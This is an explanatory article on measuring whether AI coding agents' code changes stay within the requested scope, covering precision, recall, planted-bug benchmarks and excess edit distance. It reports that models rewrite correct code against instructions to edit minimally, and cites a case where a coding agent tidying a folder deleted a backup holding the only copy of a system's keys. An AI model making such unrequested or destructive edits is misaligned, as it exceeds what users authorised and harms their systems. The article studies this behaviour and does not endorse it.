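# Precision and recall metrics for whether a code change stays within its requested scope

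## How precision and recall apply to a code change

Most programming work involves changing an existing program in response to a request, such as a bug report, a feature request, or an instruction to a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own). The change can overreach, meaning that it includes edits the request does not justify, such as rewriting a function nobody asked about. The same change can also underreach, meaning that it leaves some of the request's requirements unmet.

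Researchers have adapted precision and recall from information retrieval, the study of search systems, to measure these two errors in code changes. Precision is the share of the edits made that are justified, so overreach lowers it. Recall is the share of the requirements that the change satisfies, so underreach lowers it. Neither measure means much until someone defines what counts as one requirement, what counts as one edit, and what justifies an edit.

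### From a request to requirements

Requests for code changes are usually written in ordinary prose, typically as an issue on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A user describes what is wrong, and a developer later responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) turned 2,294 such pairs from 12 Python projects into tasks for language models. The model receives the issue and the code, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

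An issue may contain one or more demands, mixed with background and guesses about the cause. To compute recall, someone has to split this text into requirements, which are statements that a reader can check separately. Requirements engineers do the same with longer documents. *ReqGenX* (2026) describes a system that breaks old specification documents into atomic statements and links each one to its source passage. For instance, it extracts separate statements about a programming library and the operating system from one section on software interfaces.

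The requirements then need links to the code. *Feature Request Analysis and Processing* (2025), a review of research on feature requests, uses the term vertical traceability for links from a request to design documents, source code or test cases. These links help a team check whether the finished product meets the requesters' needs. They also give a rough picture of both errors, since a requirement with no linked code suggests underreach and new code with no linked requirement suggests overreach.

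How finely to split a request into requirements is a matter of judgement. A request to change two pages of a website can count as one requirement or two, so a change that handles only one page has a recall of either 0 or 1/2. Some requirements are never written down, especially the expectation that existing features will keep working. Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by planting bugs in a correct program and counting each bug as one requirement, so that they know the total in advance.

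### What a change consists of

Programmers record a change as a diff, which lists the lines removed from and added to each file. A modified line appears as one removal and one addition. Programmers also call a diff a patch, because a program can apply it to the old version of the code to produce the new one.

A code change can be divided into files, each file's changes into hunks, and each hunk into lines. The GNU diff manual defines a hunk as a group of differing lines between stretches of lines common to both files.

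Hunk boundaries depend partly on how diff matches lines between the two versions. In the manual's example, one file contains the lines a, b and c, and the other contains them in reverse order. If diff matches the two copies of c, it reports that a and b were removed from above c and that b and a were added below it. If it matches the two copies of b, it doesn't report b as changed. Both outputs describe the change correctly, so anyone who counts edits has to pick a rule. The choice of counting unit (file, hunk, line or something smaller) also affects the score.

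Precision and recall can also use a smaller unit, the node of a syntax tree. A parser, the part of a compiler or interpreter that reads source code, turns the text into this tree, in which each node is one element of the program, such as a call, a condition or an assignment. The tree omits most of the layout, so a programmer can reformat much of a file without changing any nodes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) uses this property to exclude cosmetic edits. If an edit leaves a Python file's syntax tree unchanged, ignoring documentation strings, the paper classes it as non-semantic and does not count it as a code edit.

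### Test suites, and what a pass rate hides

A test suite is a collection of test cases, each of which runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. In the suite for a SWE-bench task, some tests fail on the old code and have to pass after the change, so they stand in for the request. Other tests already pass on the old code and have to keep passing, so they stand in for the unwritten requirement that nothing else should break. Researchers call a suite used this way an oracle, a general term for any check used to decide whether a program is acceptable.

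The usual score for a coding model is its pass rate, the share of tasks on which the changed program passes the whole test suite. A three-line fix and a fifty-line rewrite that pass the same tests get the same score. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave several models a function with an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions and handling of missing values. Both the one-line fix and the 60-line version pass all five of the task's tests. The difference matters to maintainers because, as Goel and colleagues note, a large rewrite to fix a small bug is harder to review and more likely to introduce unintended changes.

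A pass rate also gives no credit for partial success. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that repairs one of several bugs in a program scores the same as one that repairs none, because the program fails its tests either way. Recall would be higher for the first model, and precision would be higher for the one-line repair than for the 60-line one.

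The number of lines a patch changes is evidence of overreach only when compared with what the request called for. The request may justify every change in a large patch but only one of the lines in a two-line patch.

### Counting both errors on one change

In a search system, a true positive is a relevant document that the system returns. A false positive is an irrelevant document that it returns, and a false negative is a relevant document that it misses. With TP, FP and FN for the three counts:

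precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Neither formula uses the true negatives, the irrelevant documents that the system correctly leaves out. This suits code changes, because the true negatives would be all the code that the change rightly left alone. A large project has so much of this code that counting it would make almost any change look accurate.

In a code change, a justified edit is a true positive, an unjustified edit is a false positive, and an unmet requirement is a false negative. Overreach corresponds to returning irrelevant documents, and underreach to missing relevant ones.

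Suppose someone asks for the login to ignore stray spaces around an email address and for the program to write every failed login to a log. The change contains three edits. Two strip the spaces, one in the website's code and one in the phone app's. The third rewords the welcome message, which nobody asked for. No edit writes failed logins to a log. Two of the three edits are justified, so precision is 2/3. The change satisfies one of the two requirements, so recall is 1/2.

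The number of true positives in this example depends on which measure one is computing. For precision it is two, because two edits are justified. For recall it is one, because the change satisfies one requirement. A search engine does not have this problem, since both of its measures count documents and the same relevant, returned documents stand on top of both fractions. With a code change, precision counts edits and recall counts requirements. If a change makes E edits, of which J are justified, and the request contains R requirements, of which the change satisfies S, then

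precision = J / E

recall = S / R

and no equation links J to S. One edit may satisfy two requirements, and one requirement may take five edits. A change that makes four of those five edits correctly and stops has a precision of 1 (if the four count as justified) and a recall of 0.

Chai and colleagues make this separation in their definitions, where the denominator of precision is the number of lines the model edited and the denominator of recall is the number of bugs they planted. Dividing the same change into smaller edits can therefore change only precision, and dividing the request into smaller requirements can change only recall. The separation also complicates combining the two metrics into a single figure, called an F-score, because they are proportions of different things.

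A model can easily score well on precision or recall alone. It gets perfect precision if it makes one edit that is clearly in scope and ignores the rest of the request. Rewriting the whole program may well meet every requirement, and recall does not penalize the unrequested edits. An empty change has a recall of 0, but its precision is undefined because there are no edits to divide by, so a benchmark needs a convention for that case.

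### Three tests of whether an edit is justified

Most edits are harder to judge than the reworded welcome message. Researchers have used three tests: whether the edit matches a reference patch, whether the oracle requires it, and whether the person who gave the task authorised it. An edit can pass one of these tests and fail another.

A reference patch is a known correct change that researchers compare another change against. It may be the developers' own patch, as with the pull requests in SWE-bench, or researchers may create the bug themselves so that they know the fix. Zhu and colleagues introduce one or two small errors into each of a set of correct functions, so undoing the errors gives them a known minimal repair. But a bug often has more than one good fix, and a valid alternative can fail the comparison. If the reference patch strips the spaces when the login page reads the address,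 a change that strips them just before the database lookup fails, even though the login works and its test would fail without the edit. To check how often this happens in their own data, Zhu and colleagues audited 100 passing repairs that went far beyond the known minimal one. Of the cases they could decide, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. So the comparison is right most of the time on small planted bugs, where the reference is about as reliable as a reference can be. A developer's patch for a real issue is a looser standard because it wasn't constructed to be minimal.

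Researchers can test whether an edit is needed by removing it, leaving the other edits in place and running the oracle again. If the oracle now rejects the program, the edit is needed. This method requires no reference patch, and it gives an unusual fix the same credit as a conventional one. However, it can miss needed edits if the tests are incomplete. Suppose the request explicitly asks for failed logins to be written to the log, but no test checks the log. Removing the edit that does this leaves every test passing, so the method doesn't count it as needed, even though it matches the developers' patch.

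Goel and colleagues applied the removal test to the developers' own patches in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks that uses those patches as its reference patches. They found that 434 of the 1,317 blocks of code, or 33%, were not needed to pass the tests. They then ran extra inputs with and without each of 432 of these blocks, and in 363 cases the program behaved differently. Most of these blocks therefore did something that the tests did not check. For this reason, Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded edits as an upper bound on the true excess, and they grade agents and developers by the same procedure before comparing them.

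Whether an edit is authorised depends on what the person permitted, not on whether the change must include it to pass the oracle. Suppose the person says to leave the settings file alone, but the change makes the login test pass by switching a setting in that file. The edit is needed because the test fails without it, but it is still unauthorised.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a test of this kind to everything an agent does on a computer, including actions that never appear in a diff. The paper defines an action as overeager if the prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorises it and it also changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location. The definition does not depend on whether the agent completes the task. In one scenario, a user asks for a folder to be tidied. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removes the junk files and so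 passes the check for task success, but it also deletes a backup containing the only copy of a live system's passwords and keys.

It is hard to tell what a user has authorised, because users rarely list what an agent must not touch. The agent has to infer the limits from context. Qu and colleagues deal with this by writing down the limits of each scenario before any agent runs. Outside a benchmark there is usually no such record, so whoever scores the change has to reconstruct what the user would have allowed.

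## Counting edited lines against planted bugs: the Precise Debugging Benchmark

Researchers who plant bugs themselves know what the fixes are, so they don't have to reconstruct what a request allowed. Chai and colleagues do this in the Precise Debugging Benchmark (PDB). They plant a known number of bugs in a correct program and ask a language model to repair it. Undoing each bug takes a known edit of one or a few lines. Recall is the share of the planted bugs that the model repairs, and precision is the share of the model's edited lines that those repairs needed.

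### Planting the bugs

The correct programs are Python solutions from two existing collections of coding problems. BigCodeBench has problems that involve calling software libraries, and LiveCodeBench has algorithmic ones. Chai and colleagues had the language models GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant the bugs.

To create a single-line bug, the model receives the problem, the correct solution and a type of fault to introduce, and must add, delete or modify exactly one line. The types come from Orthogonal Defect Classification, an older scheme for sorting software faults. "Checking" faults include off-by-one errors and negated conditions, while "algorithm" faults include wrong formulas and loops that never end. The instructions rule out typos and other easy mistakes. Chai and colleagues keep a bug only after verifying it with the program's unit tests (short automatic tests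 of what the code does), and they combine verified bugs so that each program has between one and four.

A multi-line bug is a contiguous block of two to four lines. Chai and colleagues plant these in longer programs (at least 35 lines).

The scoring relies on each bug being atomic, meaning that it is a single fault that contains no smaller fault. A one-line bug is almost automatically atomic, but a four-line block may not be. If three of the four lines are harmless, restoring the other line repairs the program, so the known fix includes more edits than necessary. If the block contains two separate faults, a model that repairs only one gets no credit, because the benchmark counts the pair as one bug. Chai and colleagues therefore filter the multi-line bugs for atomicity.

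Bugs in the same program also have to be independent, so that repairing one neither repairs nor changes another. Suppose one planted bug starts a counter one too high and another subtracts one from it at the end. Each is a fault alone, but together they cancel out and the program passes its tests. A model that leaves both in place has done nothing wrong, yet its recall is 0. Independence is harder to guarantee than atomicity because it depends on how the bugs interact.

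### Matching edits to bugs

The scoring program compares the model's output with the buggy program, lists the edited lines and groups neighbouring ones into blocks. It then determines which planted bug, if any, each edit addresses.

The simplest case is a line identical to the known fix and in the same place. The scoring program accepts it without a test. It matches what remains block by block, trying three rules in order:

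1. The model's block covers the line where a planted bug starts. A large block can cover several bugs and match all of them.
2. The unchanged lines before and after the block match those around a planted bug.
3. The block is a single line with the same content as a known fix, but in a different place.

A block that satisfies none of these rules matches no bug, and all its lines count against precision.

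A match only means that the edit is in a plausible place. To find out whether it works, the scoring program builds a test version of the code, or pseudo-revision. It starts with the buggy program, applies the model's block for the matched bug, and repairs all the other bugs with their known fixes. If this version passes the unit tests, the model has repaired the bug. Unlike an ordinary test run, this method gives credit for a repair even when the model failed to fix the other bugs. The bugs need to be independent because the model's edit has to work alongside fixes that the model didn't write.

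A successful block may still contain lines that the repair didn't need. The scoring program therefore applies the same kind of test to smaller pieces of the block, each a run of consecutive lines. The length of the shortest piece that passes is the number of essential lines in the block.

A tolerance called epsilon (ε) sets an upper limit on this search. With single-line bugs, a block can earn credit for at most 1 + ε lines per bug it matches. If no piece within the limit passes but the whole block does, the block gets credit up to the limit. The tolerance allows for a good repair that takes two lines where the known fix takes one. A block with a shorter working piece gets credit only for that piece, so the tolerance doesn't reward padding.

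Suppose a program has k planted bugs and the model edits E lines. For each matched block m that passes its test, let e(m) be the number of lines credited as essential and b(m) the number of bugs it repairs. Then

precision = Σ e(m) / E

recall = Σ b(m) / k

where both sums run over the matched blocks that pass.

### An example with two bugs

The function below should return the average of all scores that reach a pass mark. It contains two planted bugs. Line 4 should use `>=`, so that a score equal to the mark counts, and line 9 should use `/`, because `//` rounds the average down.

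```
1   def mean_pass(scores, mark):
2       total = count = 0
3       for s in scores:
4           if s > mark:
5               total += s
6               count += 1
7       if count == 0:
8           return 0
9       average = total // count
10      return average
```

A model corrects line 4 and also rewrites the last four lines:

```
4           if s >= mark:

7       if not count:
8           return 0.0
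9       mean = total / count
10      return mean
```

The model edited five lines. Line 4 matches the known fix, so it repairs the first bug and counts as one essential line. The block from lines 7 to 10 covers the second bug, on line 9. The pseudo-revision combines the known fix for line 4 with the model's version of lines 7 to 10. It passes the tests, so the model repaired both bugs and recall is 2/2, or 1.

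Precision depends on the tolerance, ε. With ε = 0, the scoring program tests each line of the block separately. None works alone. Even the corrected line 9 fails, because line 10 would still return `average`, a variable that no longer exists. The block gets the maximum of one line, and precision is 2/5. With ε = 1, the program also tests pairs of neighbouring lines and finds that lines 9 and 10 work together, so precision rises to 3/5. The edits to lines 7 and 8 get no credit at either setting.

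A second model might correct only line 9, exactly as in the known fix. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 1/2. The program would still fail its tests, whereas the first model's version passes.

### Scores on single-line and multi-line bugs

The full pool of single-line programs, PDB-Single, has 7,589 examples. Chai and colleagues dropped those that at least seven of nine reference models could solve and kept the remaining 5,751 as PDB-Single-Hard. *Precise Debugging Benchmarking (PDB)*, the documentation that accompanies the data (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), reports 256 examples in PDB-Multi, the released set of multi-line bugs.

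In the main experiments, the models received the problem description, the buggy program and strict instructions to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits, leave correct lines and comments alone, and not write a new solution from the description. The table gives the results for two of the models, in percent.

| Set | Model | Precision | Recall | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-Single | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.1 | 85.7 | 81.9 |
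| PDB-Single | GPT-5.1-Codex | 50.3 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| PDB-Single-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| PDB-Single-Hard | GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7 | 71.7 | 76.1 |
| PDB-Multi | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| PDB-Multi | GPT-5.1-Codex | 27.9 | 59.4 | 77.0 |

On PDB-Single-Hard, the two models' pass rates are less than half a point apart, but their precision differs by 32 points. The precision gap is 28 points on the full pool, so the difficulty filter didn't create it. Other models show the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the highest pass rate of the nine models tested on the full pool, 84.7%, but its precision was only 56.0%. All these models date from 2025, so the scores are better evidence about the metrics than about the newest models.

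The gap was 38 points on PDB-Multi, where Chai and colleagues set the tolerance to 1, although larger bugs might be expected to narrow it because a model that rewrites a whole passage would change fewer lines unnecessarily. On PDB-Multi, GPT-5.1-Codex passed more tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro (57.8% precision, 72.7% pass rate), but had by far the lowest precision of the three.

As the number of bugs per program rose, precision and pass rate generally moved in opposite directions. The formula for precision may explain this. If a model rewrites the same 20 lines whether the program has one bug or four, more of those lines can count as essential when there are four. At ε = 0, its precision could be at most 1/20 with one bug and 4/20 with four, even though the model is no more careful in the second case. Comparisons of precision are therefore safest between models working on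 the same programs.

### Prompts, memory and retries

Chai and colleagues tested how much the strict instructions mattered by removing the demand for minimal edits from 500 PDB-Single examples in the BigCodeBench part. Under these freeform prompts, precision and recall fell substantially for every model tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points of precision, and GPT-5.1-Codex ended below 20%. The strongest models in this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed under 60%.

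The result means that a good share of the precision in the main experiments comes from following the instruction to edit little. A model that rewrites a function after being told not to has clearly gone beyond its request. With a freeform prompt, the same rewrite is still more than the repair needed, but the user didn't forbid it. The metric gives both rewrites the same score because it measures only whether the edits were needed, so low precision alone doesn't show that a model went beyond its request.

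Models might also rewrite programs because they remember the published solutions from their training data. To test this, Chai and colleagues had a model change the structure and style of the correct solutions, but not their behaviour, before planting bugs in them. A model that reproduced the published solution from memory would then have to replace much more of the program, so its precision should fall. But average precision rose slightly, from 73.0% to 76.5% when the same model rewrote the solutions and planted the bugs, and to 75.8% when different models did the two steps. Memory may play some part, but it is unlikely to be the main reason models rewrite programs.

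Chai and colleagues also let models try again after a failure. In the iterative setting, a model had up to three attempts, and in the agentic setting it also received the unit tests and the results of running them. Pass rates and recall rose, but precision stayed flat or fell, and it was often lower in the agentic setting than in the iterative one. Claude Code had the highest precision of the agentic methods, at about 50%.

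This fits the feedback the model gets. A failed test gives it a reason to change more code, but an unnecessary edit makes a test fail only if it breaks something, so the model gets no feedback about harmless extra edits. Running the tests again can therefore help with underreach but do little about overreach, or make it worse.

### Checking the scores by hand

Automatic matching can go wrong in many ways, so Chai and colleagues checked it against human judgement. In a study that used programs from another benchmark, expert ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the benchmark's scores. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 when they have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. At 0.72, the scores are a reasonable guide to expert opinion of a set of repairs, but experts could still disagree with many of the individual scores.

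Chai and colleagues also inspected 240 repairs by hand, chosen at random from two groups: repairs that passed the tests but had imperfect precision or recall, and repairs that failed the tests but contained some correct edits.

The audit supports the precision metric fairly well. Among the passing repairs with imperfect precision, 66.8% of the edits altered blocks of correct code and 9.8% added redundant checks. Another 7.8% were complete rewrites. In one, Qwen3-Coder-480B replaced a 26-line function for sorting files into folders with one of about 40 lines. A further 13.7% were correct fixes that used more lines than necessary. The remaining 1.9% fixed real bugs in the supposedly correct solutions. The metric wrongly penalises these edits, since the models had been told to fix the bugs.

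Recall has a bigger problem. A program that passes all its tests should have no planted bugs left, yet 16.5% of the passing repairs had a recall below 1. In 70% of these cases, the model had restructured the code so much that the matching missed the fix. In another 20%, the bug had several minimal fixes and the model chose a different one from the reference. The last 10%, about 1.65% of all passing repairs, involved planted bugs that weren't independent after all.

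A working rewrite can get no credit because the scoring program tests each block of the model's edits in a pseudo-revision that omits the model's other blocks. Suppose a model repairs a bug by importing a library at the top of the file and calling it further down. The two edits form separate blocks, so the scoring program tests the call without the import and the test fails, even though the model's complete program works.

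*Precise Debugging Benchmark* puts the accuracy of its recall metric above 97.5%. That figure appears to count only the non-independent bugs as errors. If recall is meant to measure the share of requirements satisfied, a correct rewrite should receive full recall, so the metric is wrong for the 16.5% of passing repairs that have imperfect recall.

The published scores also support this. Since a program that passes its tests should have all its bugs repaired, average recall should not be much lower than the pass rate. But on PDB-Multi, GPT-5.1-Codex has a recall of 59.4% and a pass rate of 77.0%. Most of that gap must be successful repairs that the matching missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a recall of 73.9% on the same programs and a pass rate of 64.8%, so its scores show no sign of missed repairs. The metric thus seems to underrate GPT-5.1-Codex, which rewrites more, and it isn't clear from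 these figures that Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired more of the bugs. The fall in recall under freeform prompts may also reflect missed repairs. In this benchmark, some overreach therefore lowers recall as well as precision, although it is supposed to lower only precision.

The metrics are more informative about repairs that fail. The audit divided those with some correct edits into three types:

| Type of failure | Precision and recall | Share |
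|---|---|---|
| Under-repair | precision 1, recall below 1 | 31.4% |
| Imprecise repair | both below 1 | 29.4% |
| Regressive repair | recall 1, but new errors | 39.2% |

In under-repair, the model makes only necessary edits but leaves some bugs unfixed. In regressive repair, it fixes every planted bug but breaks something else. The resulting code can fail its tests and still have a recall of 1, because the scoring program checks each repair separately from the model's other edits, including the one that caused the failure. In imprecise repair, the model misses bugs and also makes unnecessary or harmful edits.

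Regressive repair is the most common type, which suggests that overreach can break a program as well as take up a reviewer's time. In nearly two fifths of these failures, the model had done everything the request required and would have passed if it had left the rest of the program alone. A developer would have to fix the remaining bugs in an under-repaired program, but find and undo the harmful edit after a regressive repair.

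### Planted bugs as a stand-in for requirements

Planting bugs gives researchers an exact count of requirements, but the scores depend on which model plants them. Averaged over the models tested, precision on PDB-Single-Hard was 61.5% for bugs planted by GPT-5.1-Codex and 49.9% for those planted by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Recall differed even more, at 83.1% and 67.6%. Most models had higher recall on bugs in the use of libraries and their versions than on other types, perhaps because such bugs are common in their training data.

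Chai and colleagues also tried the metrics on bugs from outside their own pipeline. They selected 40 single-bug programs from *DebugBench* (2024), a collection of 4,253 debugging tasks in C++, Java and Python. Of the three models tested, GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest pass rate, 90.0%, and the lowest precision, 61.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had pass rates of 87.5% and 85.0%, both with precision close to 79%. The pattern is the same as before, although with 40 programs a difference of 2.5 points in the pass rate is one program.

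*Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 introduced the bugs in DebugBench and people then inspected the results. Chai and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing these as real-world debugging tasks. The test shows that the pattern holds for bugs planted by a different model and a different team, but not that it holds for mistakes programmers make while working.

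Even a realistic bug is a simple requirement. It sits in one place, has a small known fix, and makes a test fail. The request for the login to ignore stray spaces, by contrast, needed edits in both the website and the phone app. People may be unable to agree on the smallest correct version of a new feature, and a requirement such as keeping the program easy to use may have no test. The programs in PDB are also short enough for a model to rewrite in full, which is hardly possible with a large project.

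Claude Sonnet 4.5's recall of 81.4% on PDB-Single-Hard therefore measures how well it finds and repairs small faults in short Python programs, and may be a poor guide to how often it would leave out part of a longer request. The precision scores probably generalize better, at least as a warning. If a model edits correct lines when the repair needs only one line and its instructions forbid other changes, there is little reason to expect it to be more careful with a request whose limits are vague.

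## Measuring how far a repair exceeds the smallest known fix

A model that edits two lines where one was needed has the same precision as a model that edits 40 lines where 20 were needed, although the second has rewritten far more of the program. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure overreach by how much further the model moved the program from its original version than the smallest known fix would have.

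### Corrupting programs by rule

Zhu and colleagues start from 400 BigCodeBench problems and their correct solutions. A program plants bugs by altering each solution's syntax tree according to a fixed list of 14 types of corruption, whereas Chai and colleagues had language models plant the bugs in their benchmark. The program may turn `<` into `<=`, swap `max` for `min`, shift a list index by one or reverse a sort order. Zhu and colleagues kept a corrupted solution only if it failed the original tests. Of the 400 corrupted solutions, 232 have one corruption and 168 have two.

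The known repairs undo the corruptions. Half of them (50.2%) change a single token, a unit of code such as a name, an operator or a bracket. Another 41.6% change two tokens, and none changes more than two lines. The functions are also short, with about ten executable lines on average and 34 at most.

The reference repair isn't always the smallest possible. In a later experiment with other types of corruption, 8.5% of correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference did. These bugs are so small that the difference can only be a token or two, so the reference is still a good baseline.

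### Excess distance and added complexity

The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Zhu and colleagues count tokens, so replacing a long name costs no more than replacing a short one. They first strip out comments and formatting, and they divide the distance by the number of tokens in the longer version, which gives a value between 0 and 1. If C is the corrupted program, G the known repair, M the model's repair and d this normalized distance, then

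excess distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a function should return every score that reaches a pass mark, but the corrupted version leaves out scores equal to the mark:

```
return [s for s in scores if s > mark]
```

This line has 12 tokens. The known repair replaces `>` with `>=`, so d(G, C) is 1/12, or 0.083. A model makes the same correction and adds a check for an empty list:

```
if not scores:
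    return []
return [s for s in scores if s >= mark]
```

The check adds seven tokens, although the original line already returns an empty list when there are no scores. The model made eight token edits, and its version has 19 tokens, so d(M, C) is 8/19, or 0.421. The excess distance is 0.421 − 0.083 = 0.338.

The same check in a longer function would give a much lower excess distance. In a function of 102 tokens, the median in this benchmark, it would be 8/109 − 1/102, or about 0.064. Precision counted in tokens would be 1/8 in both cases, because it measures the share of the model's edits that the repair needed. Since excess distance depends on the share of the function that the model changed, comparing it across models is safest when they work on the same functions.

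A short edit can also make code harder to follow, so Zhu and colleagues report a second measure, added cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity, a score from the code-analysis company SonarSource, rises with each branch or loop, and by more when these are nested. Added cognitive complexity is the score of the model's repair minus that of the known one. The check for an empty list adds one point. Renaming every variable in a function would add none but would produce a large excess distance.

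### Why failed repairs don't count

Both measures cover only repairs that pass the tests. If Zhu and colleagues had included failures, models that changed nothing would have scored best. A model that returns the corrupted program unchanged has a d(M, C) of 0, so in the example its excess distance would be −0.083, lower than the known repair's.

Scoring only successful repairs makes models harder to compare, because each model's average covers a different set of programs. A weak model's average covers only its few successes, which are probably the easier cases. When Zhu and colleagues compare a model with and without reasoning (extra text it generates before answering), they avoid this problem by using only the programs that both versions repaired.

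Excess distance also does not measure underreach. If a program has two bugs and the model fixes only one, the program still fails and drops out of the average, just as it would if the model had fixed neither. Recall in the Precise Debugging Benchmark would be 1/2 in this case.

### What one extra clause does to the edits

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 settings, each a model with or without reasoning, on two versions of the request. The generic version ended with "Fix and complete my function." The explicit version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible." The table shows the pass rate in percent and the mean excess distance for some of the settings.

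| Setting | Pass rate, generic | Excess, generic | Pass rate, explicit | Excess, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8 | 0.070 | 93.2 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8 | 0.299 | 83.5 | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5 | 0.275 | 77.0 | 0.210 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 71.3 | 0.438 | 78.5 | 0.228 |
| Mean of all 50 | 81.5 | 0.195 | 83.7 | 0.131 |

The added clause lowered the mean excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131, with a reduction in every setting. Added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%. The pass rate rose by 2.3 points on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1) and in 40 of the 50 settings, so on these tasks, asking for restraint didn't make models leave more bugs unfixed. One likely reason for the higher pass rate is that a model that changes less correct code has fewer chances to break it, which would fit the regressive repairs Chai and colleagues found.

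The generic request, like the freeform prompts in the Precise Debugging Benchmark, contained no instruction against extra edits. The 0.131 that remains under the explicit request is therefore better evidence of overreach than the original 0.195.

Stricter wording reduced the excess further. On Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, a limit of three edited lines cut the excess distance from 0.123 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged. Telling the model to locate the bug before fixing it gave an excess distance of 0.050 and a pass rate of 81.3%, compared with 79.0% for the generic request.

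### Reasoning, model size and type of bug

Reasoning had no consistent effect. Under the generic request, it slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models compared, but not for Claude Opus 4.7. It also substantially increased the complexity that GPT-5.5 added. Under the explicit request, reasoning made repairs smaller and simpler for Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but larger and more complex for DeepSeek V3.2.

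Larger models' repairs didn't reliably stay closer to the smallest known fix either. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The pass rate generally rose with size, but the excess distance under the generic request also rose, from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The smallest versions' scores mean little because they come from the few programs those models repaired.

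The type of bug mattered more. Errors in slice bounds, which select part of a list, led to the largest rewrites, with a mean excess of 0.353. List indexing (0.244) and sort order (0.239) came next. Inverted conditions had a lower excess, 0.207, but added the most complexity. Slice errors also had the highest pass rate of the six types listed, 87.4%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the ranking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a wrong index can look like a sign of wider problems, such as missing checks on the input. The top position of slice errors is less certain than the rest of the ranking, because only 3 of the 568 corruptions in the main set are of this type.

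To classify the extra edits, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. It labelled 64.2% of them as having broad checks or fallbacks and 63.2% as rewriting the flow of data, with many in both categories. It labelled 34.7% as changing the function's outputs or side effects. For example, one function was supposed to write measurements to a file as separate records, one per line, but GPT-5.5's repair wrote them as a single array, and the program still passed. Software that reads the file line by line would probably stop working. Five models that independently labelled a sample agreed only moderately on which repairs changed outputs or side effects, so that percentage is less certain than the other two.

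### Do developers agree with the score?

Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs, hiding which model had written each one. For each pair, the developers chose the repair that was easier to review and the one that was more faithful to the original code. When a majority had a preference, they chose the repair with the lower excess distance in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. Added cognitive complexity predicted their choices much less accurately, at 72.7% and 69.2%, so it works better as a supplement to excess distance than as a replacement.

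The developers were personal acquaintances of the researchers, although they couldn't see the scores. A bigger limitation is that they were comparing two repairs, and a developer can say which of two patches is more faithful without deciding whether either contains anything unjustified.

The audit of 100 high-excess repairs that produced the earlier 82.3% figure addressed that question more directly. A single annotator judged that 79 repairs contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. The 82.3% figure excludes the unclear cases and has a fairly wide 95% confidence interval, from 73.5% to 88.6%. Roughly one in six high-scoring repairs was therefore a valid alternative fix rather than overreach. That error rate is tolerable when comparing averages over hundreds of programs, but it makes excess distance a weak basis for rejecting a particular patch.

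The audit can't show how often a repair with a low score contains an unjustified edit. For example, changing a default time limit from 30 seconds to 3 alters only one token, so it adds little to the distance, however much it affects the program's users.

### ExcessCode and lines that no test runs

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced CanItEdit, a set of 105 hand-written Python editing tasks, and an earlier measure, ExcessCode, that needs no reference patch. ExcessCode is the fraction of changed lines that the test suite never runs, averaged over passing solutions. The program didn't need those lines to pass the tests.

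ExcessCode misses unnecessary lines if the tests run them. In the pass-mark example, any test would run `if not scores:`, so ExcessCode would not count that line as excess. It would count `return []` as excess only if no test used an empty list. A model could rewrite a whole function and score 0, provided the tests ran every new line. Like the removal test, ExcessCode can also penalize justified edits when the tests are incomplete. Cassano and colleagues reduced this problem by making their tests run every line of each reference solution, but a model may meet the same requirement with different lines that the tests don't run.

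The published scores are also hard to interpret. On detailed instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.15 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.47, but GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.00 on brief ones. One small model scored 2.79, although a fraction of changed lines can't exceed 1. The code printed in *Can It Edit?* doesn't fully explain that score. Its numerator includes every line the tests missed, including lines the model didn't change, and its denominator appears to include unchanged lines.

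ExcessCode remains in use despite these problems. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code* (2025) reports ExcessCode scores for several models, including 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on detailed instructions.

### Patch size relative to developers' patches

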